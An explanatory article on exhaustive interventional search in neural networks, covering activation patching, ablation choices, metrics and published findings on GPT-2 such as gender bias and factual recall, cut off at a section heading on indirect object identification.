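# Exhaustive interventional search for the parts of a neural network that cause a behaviour

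## What does it mean to search every unit by intervention?

An exhaustive interventional search is a way to find which parts of a trained neural network cause a particular behaviour. The researcher lists the parts to test, such as every neuron or every attention head, and picks a behaviour that a single number can measure. The researcher then changes each part in turn while the network is running, records how much the number changes, and restores the part before moving to the next. The parts with the largest effects are the candidate causes of the behaviour.

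The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from the computations inside it. In the 1980s, networks were small enough for people to inspect every neuron and weight by hand. As networks grew, this became impossible, and for some years researchers relied mostly on visualisations and correlations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the popularity of systematic intervention to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which scored individual neurons and attention heads for their part in gender bias. According to the survey, the results of exhaustive search are comprehensive, causal, and fairly precise when the parts are as small as neurons, and the researcher doesn't need a theory beforehand of where in the network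 the computation happens. The survey gives no figures for these advantages. Whether they hold depends on what counts as a part, what the researcher does to it, and what "comprehensive" and "precise" mean.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, splits "The nurse said that" into four tokens, each at its own position.

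At every position the model keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. It starts out as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds something to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, writes one layer's step in simplified form as

r_next(t) = r(t) + Attn(r)_t + MLP(r(t))

where r(t) is the residual stream at position t. The first addition comes from the attention heads. A head assigns weights to the positions up to its own and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. Heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Its inner elements are the MLP neurons, and the activation of each is a single number. After the last layer the model turns the residual stream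 at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a fixed formula converts them into probabilities. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, so 144 heads.

Researchers use "neuron" to mean different things. Vig and colleagues mean one coordinate of a layer's representation of a word, while Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a paper on making these searches more efficient, mean an element inside the MLP. An MLP typically has 1.5 to 4 times as many of these elements as the layer's vector has coordinates, so two searches over "every neuron" of the same model can cover quite different sets of units.

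### From the model to a list of units

Each part of a transformer takes its input from earlier parts and passes its output to later ones, so the model forms a graph. Kramár and colleagues draw an arrow from one part to another whenever the output of the first is a direct input to the second. The graph starts at the prompt and ends at the logits. The researcher decides how finely to divide the model into units. A unit is whatever the search changes as one thing, such as a layer, a head or a neuron. Kramár and colleagues split each head into four smaller units, which are its output and the query, key and value vectors from which the head computes that output.

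Searching over very coarse units doesn't show which part of the model causes a behaviour. All the information in the model has to pass through each layer, as Mueller and colleagues point out, so replacing a layer's whole output with its output on a different prompt makes the model give exactly the answer to that other prompt. Every layer would get the same score. Searches over layers avoid this by changing one position at a time. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the characters in a word, describes an intervention on the hidden state at every combination of layer and token position.

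Position matters for small units too, because the same head runs at every position with the same weights but different inputs. It may matter a great deal at "nurse" and not at all at "said". Kramár and colleagues therefore count each copy of a unit at each position as a separate node in the graph. On the four tokens of "The nurse said that", the 144 heads of GPT-2 small become 576 units, or 2,304 if each head is split in four. Vig and colleagues change each neuron only at the word for the profession, so each neuron counts once.

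### Why overwriting an activation shows more than reading it

The easiest way to study activations is to look at them, often with a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations, such as the gender of the person in the sentence. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about gender, but the model may not use it. The information may be there by coincidence, as Vig and colleagues note, and it is hard to separate what the model has learned from what the probe has learned. Mueller and colleagues warn that probing can produce many false positives for this reason. Attention maps, which show how much weight each head gives to each position, have much the same weakness. A head could put nearly all of its weight on "nurse" and bring in information that has no effect on later parts of the model.

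In an intervention, the researcher sets a unit's activation to another value and recomputes everything downstream. If the output changes, the activation made a difference to it, because every other change resulted from that one.

Medical trials have to compare groups of patients because nobody can observe how a patient who took drug A would have done on drug B. Vig and colleagues point out that researchers studying a network do not have this problem. They can run the same sentence twice, once with the change and once without, and the difference between the two outcomes is the causal effect of that change for that sentence.

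### What a sweep needs

A sweep performs one intervention for each unit on a list. It needs the list, some prompts, an intervention and a metric. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in which they run a model on the prompt "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace the output of one MLP layer with the saved output, and see how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. They repeat this for every MLP layer. Here the list is the MLP layers, the intervention is activation patching (giving a unit the activation it had on another prompt), and the metric is calculated from the two logits. Researchers can also replace the activation with zero or an average, and the choice affects which units stand out.

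*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, describes testing a single unit with three runs of the model: one for each of the two prompts and one with the patch. The first two runs can be reused for every unit, so searching N units takes N + 2 runs per pair of prompts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so searching them all takes 146 runs if each head counts as one unit.

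The prompts define the behaviour, and a patch can only detect units that respond to the difference between them. Both prompts in the example are in English and ask for a location, so units that process the language or the form of the question have roughly the same activation in both runs, and swapping those activations has little effect.

Kramár and colleagues write the effect of a unit n as follows:

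I(n) = L(output on the clean prompt with n overwritten) − L(output on the clean prompt)

L is the metric. The behaviour occurs on the clean prompt, and the new value for n is its activation on a matched counterfactual prompt. They average I(n) over many pairs of prompts and rank the units by the absolute value of this average.

Where the sign matters, its meaning depends on the metric and the order of subtraction. The metric in this paper is the negative log probability of the right token, so a positive I(n) means that overwriting the unit harmed performance. If the metric is the right logit minus the wrong one, the same harm gives a negative number. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, clean minus overwritten, which also reverses the sign.

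The average also hides some effects. Kramár and colleagues found units that had a real effect on only one prompt, for instance because they respond to a particular name, and such units look unimportant when averaged over the whole set. If a unit raised the metric on half the pairs and lowered it equally on the other half, its average effect would be zero.

### A worked example: the nurse and the man

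Vig and colleagues wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes. They gave it prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Then they replaced the profession with a word that specifies a gender.

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | "he" ÷ "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

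The last column shows their metric, which is the probability of the word that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the word that fits it. A model without bias would score 1 on the nurse sentence. For a profession with a male stereotype, such as "doctor", the metric is the probability of "she" divided by the probability of "he", and the replacement word is "woman".

The total effect is the change in this ratio when "man" replaces "nurse", as a proportion of where it started:

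total effect = (13.1 − 0.14) / 0.14 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

(The two unrounded ratios give about 93.8.) Vig and colleagues divide by the starting value because the ratios vary a lot from sentence to sentence.

So far this involves only the text. To bring in a unit, they borrow from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In the standard illustration, a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also acts on the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In the network, the change of word corresponds to the drug and a neuron corresponds to the aspirin.

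The direct effect, in this sense, is what the change of word does when the neuron cannot take part. The researcher runs "The man said that" but holds the neuron at the value it had for "nurse". The indirect effect is what the change does through the neuron alone. The text stays as "The nurse said that", and only the neuron gets the value it would have had for "man". For a single neuron the measurement of the indirect effect goes like this:

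1. Run "The man said that" and save the neuron's activation at the position of "man".
2. Run "The nurse said that" and record the ratio of "he" to "she", which is 0.14.
3. Run "The nurse said that" again, overwrite the neuron at the position of "nurse" with the saved activation, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Divide the new ratio by 0.14 and subtract 1.

Suppose the ratio in step 3 is 0.21, an invented figure. The indirect effect is then 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5. Suppose also that "The man said that", with the neuron held at its "nurse" value, gives a ratio of 12.6, also invented. The direct effect is then 12.6 / 0.14 − 1 = 89. The two effects add up to 89.5, while the total effect was 92.6. They would add up to exactly the total effect in a linear model, but a transformer is not linear, so they may not.

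When the metric is the ratio, the indirect effect is I(n) divided by the starting ratio. With "nurse" as the clean prompt, I(n) is 0.21 − 0.14 = 0.07, and dividing by 0.14 gives 0.5 again. Vig and colleagues averaged such effects over 2,873 sentences, built from 17 templates and 169 professions, and found that a small part of the network accounted for much of the bias.

The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" have a second meaning in this literature. Kramár and colleagues apply them to the unit's own effect, I(n). The direct part reaches the output straight from the unit, and the indirect part passes through later units. The neuron at "nurse" may have a large indirect effect as Vig and colleagues define it, but its direct effect on the next word, as Kramár and colleagues define it, has to be zero. This is because the model computes the next word from the residual stream at "that",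 and only attention heads in later layers can carry anything there from "nurse".

### Necessary and sufficient units

A set of units is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives the removal of everything else. A sweep tests only one unit at a time, and the direction of the patch determines whether it gives evidence about necessity or sufficiency. Putting counterfactual activations into the clean run (noising) shows which units the model needs to maintain the behaviour. Putting clean activations into the counterfactual run (denoising) shows which units are enough to restore it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, builds in the same distinction, recommending noising to find the components that must stay intact and denoising to find those that can flip the verdict alone.

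Neither property implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". The counterfactual prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the representation of either word breaks the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. Only denoising the neuron restores the behaviour. Denoising the head alone is not enough, because the neuron still lacks "Peace".

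Patching in the neuron's saved activation is enough to restore the behaviour here, but the neuron is not a sufficient set in the stronger sense given above. The activation was saved from a run in which the head was working normally, so it already includes the head's effect. If the neuron had to compute its own activation with random values in place of the head and the two words, "Prize" would not come back.

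### Comprehensiveness, precision and the meaning of "exhaustive"

Comprehensiveness is the share of the units responsible for a behaviour that a search finds, and precision is the share of the units it reports that really are responsible. Suppose that 20 heads produce a behaviour, and that a search reports 25 heads, 15 of them among the 20. Its comprehensiveness is 75% and its precision 60%. The five heads it missed are false negatives and the ten it reported wrongly are false positives. (Mueller and colleagues use "precise" more loosely, and tie it to the use of small units.)

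Both figures depend on where the researcher draws the line between a large effect and a small one, since a sweep scores every unit but does not sort them into two groups. They also require some independent knowledge of which units are responsible, which is hard to get. Kramár and colleagues, who test fast approximations, treat the result of patching every unit as the truth and count an approximation's false negatives against it. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes a full sweep correct by definition, so it cannot show whether the sweep itself misses anything.

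An exhaustive search intervenes on every unit in a chosen list, but not on every combination of those units. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, testing each head takes 144 interventions, while testing every non-empty combination would take 2^144 − 1, or about 2 × 10^43, which is infeasible. The search also can't find units outside the list, so a sweep over heads cannot identify individual neurons. If the model stores a concept as a direction in the residual stream, a weighted mixture of many coordinates, no list can be complete because there are infinitely many candidate directions.

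## What replaces a unit's activity, and how is the effect measured?

Two researchers can search the same units of the same model and produce different lists of the units that cause a given behaviour. A unit has no off setting, so each researcher has to choose a value to replace its activity, as well as a measure of how much the output changed.

Much of the evidence about these choices comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small does this well, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads involved, largely by manual inspection. Later researchers can compare the results of their sweeps with that set of heads.

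### Zero and the average

The simplest replacement is zero, so the sweep measures how well the model does with the unit switched off. But zero has no special meaning for most units, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4.8 and 5.2. During training, the later layers only received values close to 5, and they may depend on that value as a constant. Setting the neuron to zero removes the constant, so the output may get much worse even if the small variation around 5 carries no information about the prompt.

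Mean ablation replaces the unit's activity with its average over a dataset, which would be about 5 here. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so mean ablation tests whether the unit's variation from prompt to prompt matters. The result depends on the dataset, because the average keeps whatever the prompts have in common. In IOI sentences, this includes the fact that a name comes next, so a head that supplies only that information will look unimportant.

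The average can also be a value that the unit never takes. If a neuron's activation is always near −1 or near +1, its average may be close to 0. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama found some neurons with two such peaks, although the activations of most clustered around zero. They proposed peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. When they overwrote a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. With activations taken from random or machine-generated text, it fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%. But in RoBERTa, another language model, zero did less damage than the peak value once 90% of the neurons were overwritten. These experiments overwrote thousands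 of neurons together, so they measure how destructive each replacement is, not how it ranks single units.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five most important heads for a set of school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Those five heads therefore matter under both replacements, but the study used zero ablation throughout its main work, and a sweep with mean ablation might have picked a different five.

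### An activation from another prompt

A third option is to use the unit's activation from a different prompt. This is called resample ablation when the researcher draws that prompt at random from the dataset. It removes what the unit conveyed about the current prompt, but it also inserts information about another one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the damage from removal "deletion" and the damage from insertion "spoofing". Their example is a model that has two possible inputs and relies on one unit to tell them apart. Without that unit's information, the sensible output is 50% for each label, and the KL divergence from the original output is log 2, about 0.69. If the unit instead has its activation from the other input, the model gives 100% to the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

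A matched counterfactual prompt tests only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompt determines what the sweep can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several changes to the IOI sentence. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" finds the parts of the model that track which person is the indirect object, while replacing all the names with new ones finds every part that deals with the names. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* studies letter counting, where the counterfactual can change the word in "The number of a's in apple is", the letter, or both.

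*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) shows that the choice of replacement prompt can determine whether a layer appears to matter. Models were given the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", with eight examples and a number for which the answer was "dog". The residual stream at the last token was then replaced, one layer at a time, with its value from another prompt whose answer was "cat". One such prompt had a number that was too small, and another had a number that still passed the test but a rule with its two answers swapped. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, patching from the prompt with the small number changed the answer essentially every time, while patching from the one with the swapped rule almost never did. One layer later, patching from the swapped-rule prompt changed the answer 99% of the time. A researcher who had used only the swapped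 rule would have concluded that layer 22 had no part in the behaviour.

An activation from a real prompt is a value that the unit takes in normal use, but its combination with the other units' values may never occur. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with two neurons whose joint states fill a disc of radius r. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc. Patching the first neuron's value from the first state into the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Enough patches will always produce a state outside the original shape, unless that shape is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. Li and Janson make the stronger claim that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any change to one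 neuron produces an abnormal state.

Grant and colleagues call a patched state's divergence from normal states harmless when it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious when it activates pathways that are dormant in normal use. A pernicious patch can produce the output the researcher hoped for through a mechanism the model never uses in normal operation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that discarding the patches that land furthest from the normal states doesn't solve this problem, because harmless and pernicious patches both increase the distance.

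### Gaussian noise in the input

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced another method to find where models store facts. They took the embeddings of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", which are the vectors with which its tokens enter the model, and added Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. They then ran the model on the noisy embeddings and put back clean activations to see which ones restored the right answer.

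The experiment tests which activations are enough to restore an answer after noise is added to the subject's embeddings. It is practical because it doesn't need a second prompt with the same number of tokens. But the noisy embeddings correspond to no word, and the layers above them receive inputs unlike anything in training. The result is also sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise, the model can still produce the right answer, so there is no lost answer to restore.

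### The constant that does least damage

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could do without a unit, if everything else stayed the same. They replace the unit A with a single constant for all prompts, and choose the constant that damages the output least:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

X is a prompt drawn at random from the task, M(X) is the model's normal output, and M_A(X, a) is its output when unit A is fixed at the value a. L measures the difference between the two outputs, here by KL divergence. The unit's importance, Δ_opt, is the expected difference when A is fixed at a*. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from A's mean value and improve it by gradient descent.

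Zero, the mean and the activation from a randomly drawn prompt are, like a*, independent of the current prompt. Li and Janson prove that no such replacement can do less damage than a*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected damage is an average of the damage from each constant, which cannot be lower than the minimum. They conclude that any damage beyond Δ_opt comes from the replacement value, since a* also removes all the information the unit carried about the prompt.

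They measured this excess on IOI for the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small. The table gives the median unit's Δ_opt as a share of the damage from each replacement. It also gives the rank correlation between each method's ordering of the units and the ordering from matched counterfactual prompts.

| Replacement | Δ_opt as a share of the damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
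|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

So for a typical unit, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. The ranking of units also changed, most of all under zero ablation. Optimal ablation's high correlation with counterfactual patching counts in its favour only if counterfactual patching is a good guide, which Li and Janson argue it is when a suitable prompt exists.

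Optimal ablation can also replace Gaussian noise on the input. In GPT-2 XL, this gave a much sharper picture of which layers matter. With optimal ablation, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no window of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7%, against 7.0% with noise.

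Finding the constant a* requires a separate optimisation for each unit. Some spoofing can also remain, because a unit that normally conveys exact information may have no neutral value. The definition also allows a* to be a value that the unit never takes, and Li and Janson concede that a* might activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task.

### Noising and denoising, step by step

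The researcher can patch in either direction with a pair of prompts. For example, the clean prompt could be the IOI sentence, and the counterfactual prompt could be "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to", for which the right answer is "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In this example, it is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the counterfactual one (the numbers are invented).

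To noise an attention head:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and record the metric, +4.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and let the later layers recompute. Suppose the metric falls to +1.

To denoise the same head:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the counterfactual prompt and record the metric, −4.
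3. Run the counterfactual prompt again with the saved output in place. Suppose the metric rises to −3.

Researchers usually express such results as a share of the gap between the two prompts:

recovery = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

Recovery is 0 when the output matches the counterfactual run and 1 when it matches the clean run. Noising left a recovery of (1 + 4) / 8 = 0.625, so it removed 37.5% of the gap. Denoising restored (−3 + 4) / 8 = 12.5% of it. The two figures can differ because every other unit starts from its clean state in noising and from its counterfactual state in denoising. Each method can therefore miss units that the other finds.

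As in the "Nobel Peace" example, a large drop under noising is evidence that the head is necessary, and a large recovery under denoising is evidence that its saved activation is sufficient. Zero, mean and optimal ablation of a unit belong with noising because they disrupt a normal run. The method of Meng and colleagues is a form of denoising.

Heimersheim and Nanda find that noising tends to be very sensitive and denoising rather insensitive. For a first sweep, they recommend prompts that differ in one small respect, which brings the two methods closer together.

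### Four ways to measure the change

The usual metrics are the probability of the right answer, its logarithm, the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and the KL divergence from the clean output. They can give very different results for a unit that makes the right answer less likely.

In a toy example, the vocabulary has three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the". Their logits are 5, 1 and 3 on the clean prompt, and 1, 5 and 3 on the counterfactual prompt. The researcher denoises two heads in turn. Head A's clean output raises the logit of "Mary" by 2, and head B's lowers it by 2.

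| Run | Probability of "Mary" | Log probability | Logit difference | KL divergence from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.016 | −4.14 | −4 | 3.40 |
| Head A patched | 0.107 | −2.24 | −2 | 1.77 |
| Head B patched | 0.002 | −6.13 | −6 | 5.12 |

The two heads are equally strong when measured by logit difference, with effects of +2 and −2. When measured by probability, head A has an effect of +0.091 and head B only −0.014. A researcher who reports only heads whose effect exceeds 0.05 in size will miss head B. The probability was only 0.016 to begin with, so no head could have lowered it by more than that. Log probability and KL divergence both reveal head B here.

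Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference in most cases, because each unit adds something to the residual stream and the logits are a nearly linear function of the total. Probability isn't linear in this way, so adding 2 to a logit can raise it by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Log probability avoids the floor at zero but barely rises once the model is nearly certain. It also can't separate a head that raises the logit for "Mary" from one that raises the logits for all names, whereas the logit difference between two names doesn't change when a head raises both equally.

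But a patch that breaks the model can also raise the logit difference. If a patch into the counterfactual run made all the tokens' logits equal, the difference would go from −4 to 0, and the recovery would be 50% even though the output no longer carried any information. Looking at the two logits separately exposes this. Thavarasa and Sukumar guard against it by counting a changed answer only when the two possible answers have a combined probability of at least 30%. With this rule, patching in random vectors changed the answer only about 2% of the time.

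KL divergence compares the whole output distribution, so the researcher doesn't have to name a right and a wrong answer, but it also registers changes unrelated to the behaviour. In noising, it starts at zero and can only rise, so it doesn't show whether a unit was helping or hurting.

### What Zhang and Nanda found in 2023

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic comparison of these choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They used denoising throughout and compared two ways of damaging the prompt: adding Gaussian noise and replacing key tokens with similar ones.

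For IOI, they took 500 prompts and corrupted the second mention of the subject, either by adding noise or by replacing it with the other name. They restored each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads they detected in each of the main groups described by Wang and colleagues, with probability as the metric.

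| Group of heads | Heads in group | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers (copy the right name to the output) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative name movers (push the right name down) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S-inhibition heads (steer name movers off the repeated name) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Duplicate token heads (signal that a name is repeated) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction heads (also help to detect the repetition) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

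Each method found 6 of the 13 heads, but not the same 6. Noise also made one early head that helps with the task appear to harm it.

The negative name mover that token replacement missed is a real example of head B. After the replacement, the probability of the right name was about 0.03. The head's effect on that probability was −0.022, but detection required an effect below −0.027. Zhang and Nanda detected the head when they used logit difference as the metric.

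Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the mechanism itself as well as removing information, so they examined the name mover heads. On clean prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the two names, while under noise the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

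On a second task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, the lists differed more. With probability as the metric, token replacement identified three helpful heads and noise identified seven, with two in common. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, restoring five MLP layers at a time produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise but not with token replacement. The noise peak was two to five times as high as the one from token replacement. On arithmetic problems, token replacement sometimes produced the sharper peaks, so no simple correction would convert one set of results into the other.

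The apparent location of factual recall also depended on the metric. With token replacement, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token seemed to matter more by probability and the middle tokens by logit difference.

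The results also depended on which words Zhang and Nanda corrupted. Corrupting the first two names in the IOI sentence and leaving the repeated one unchanged revealed all three name movers under most combinations of method and metric, but none of the S-inhibition heads. They recommend token replacement and logit difference, and trying several choices of word to corrupt. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and did not compare noising.

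### Later evidence that the ranking depends on these choices

More recent studies vary many choices at once, and mostly rank the connections between units. They keep the strongest connections as a circuit, a proposed account of which parts of the network carry out the behaviour. They usually estimate the effects from gradients because patching every connection takes a lot of compute. Some of the disagreement they find may therefore come from the estimates.

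Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, avoided this problem in one experiment by computing the exact effects in GPT-2 small. Even then, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its average. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with estimated effects, they changed only the replacement method, from mean ablation to counterfactual patching. On the task with the years, the circuits found with the two methods shared 57% of all the connections that appeared in either. On a grammar task they shared 96%, so how much the choice of method matters can depend on the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, changing the amount of Gaussian noise also changed the circuit.

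A better estimator can reduce some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduced an estimator whose circuits were at least as consistent, across fresh samples of the same kind of prompt, as those from an estimator Méloux and colleagues had used. This addresses variation between samples of prompts, but not which replacement or metric to use.

In the largest test, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and IOI, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. 47.9% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and 43.6% placed it mainly in late ones. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement of where the behaviour lies and how many parts it involves, and 73% of pairs gave different statements. Fixing the metric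 lowered this to 59%, the largest reduction from fixing any single choice. The combination of replacement type and damaged prompt accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size.

Differences in size explain much of the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers they implicated, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for randomly drawn circuits.

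## What have searches over every unit found?

In most published sweeps, a small share of the units accounts for most of the measured effect, though the choice of replacement and metric can change which units a sweep picks out. In an early example from 2019, Michel and colleagues set the output of each of the 144 attention heads in BERT, a Google language model, to zero in turn. Most heads contributed very little, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of such experiments by Kadem and Zheng.

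The best-known sweeps date from 2020 to 2022 and used GPT-2, whose main versions have between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. These models are long out of date, but later studies adopted the sweeps' methods and often their conclusions.

### Gender bias in GPT-2 (2020)

Vig and colleagues swept over neurons, using the profession sentences described earlier, and separately over attention heads. For the heads they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" makes "she" the nurse, which fits the stereotype, while "was screaming" makes "she" the farmer. The metric is the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring".

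For each head, they ran the sentence ending in "she" but gave the head the attention weights it had when the sentence ended in "he". This changed how much the head attended to each word. They tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 87 sentences, or about 12,500 patched runs. A few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the others. A copy of the model with random weights did not show this pattern, so the pattern came from training.

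Vig and colleagues then asked how many heads it takes to match the effect of patching all 144 at once. They built up groups of heads in two ways:

- Top-k selection ranks the heads by their individual effects and patches the best k together.
- Greedy selection starts with the strongest head, tests every remaining head in combination with it, adds the one that raises the effect most, and repeats.

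Greedy selection can avoid picking two heads that do the same job, but it needs more tests. Choosing ten heads takes 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 tests per sentence, while top-k selection needs only the original 144 and one more for each group. Both methods reached the full effect with ten heads, and the first six that greedy selection chose were all in layers 4 and 5. In the four smaller versions of GPT-2, 6% to 8% of the heads were enough on this dataset, and 4% to 5% on a similar one.

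The neuron sweep covered every coordinate of the word embeddings and of each layer's output, which is 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons in GPT-2 small. Greedy selection required too much computation, so the researchers used top-k selection and added neurons in sets of 96. Patching about 400 neurons (4%) had the same effect as patching all of them, and 57% of those 400 were in the embeddings and the first layer.

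Despite these results, the remaining units may still affect the behaviour. Many heads and neurons reduced the effect, so the total includes contributions that cancel. For example, if four heads contribute +6, +4, +3 and −3, the total is 10. The first two heads alone match that total because the contributions of the other two cancel.

The neurons' separate effects also predict their joint effect poorly. In GPT-2 small, patching the neurons one at a time gives effects that sum to 4.0, while patching them all together gives an effect of 112.3. For heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%. Vig and colleagues take the neuron result as evidence that neurons amplify one another. The metric may explain part of the gap, because it is a ratio of probabilities, and changes that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. If ten neurons each raise the ratio by 60%, their separate effects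 sum to 6, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.6^10, or about 110, which is an effect of about 109.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL (2022)

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched a larger model using coarser units. They used 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it continues with "Seattle". Each unit was a hidden state, the residual stream after one layer at one token. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt has 480 hidden states, and the search covered all of them.

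Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's embeddings and restored one clean state at a time. The noise lowered the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states in either of two regions recovered much of this loss. One region was in the last layers at the last token, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other, which they call the early site, was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single state there at layer 15, the best layer, recovered 8.7 points on average.

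They repeated the sweep with the outputs of the MLPs and attention layers to see which was responsible. Restoring one output at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers together. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring ten layers centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points. These figures show that the effect is concentrated in a region of the model, but don't identify any single MLP or attention layer. Zhang and Nanda could not reproduce the peak in the MLPs when they replaced tokens instead of adding noise.

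Meng and colleagues also tested whether the early hidden states act through the MLPs. They restored a hidden state as before but held the later MLPs at that token to their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. So the answer depends on something the middle MLPs do with the subject, but the experiment doesn't settle whether they store the fact.

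The averages make the early site look more uniform than it is. Picking the best layer separately for each statement raised the gain at the last subject token from 8.7 to about 11 points. In some statements, the last subject token hardly mattered. The decisive token was "Windows" in a statement about who makes "Windows Media Player", and it was not "Electric" in one about the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". The general pattern held in other models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

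### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small (2022)

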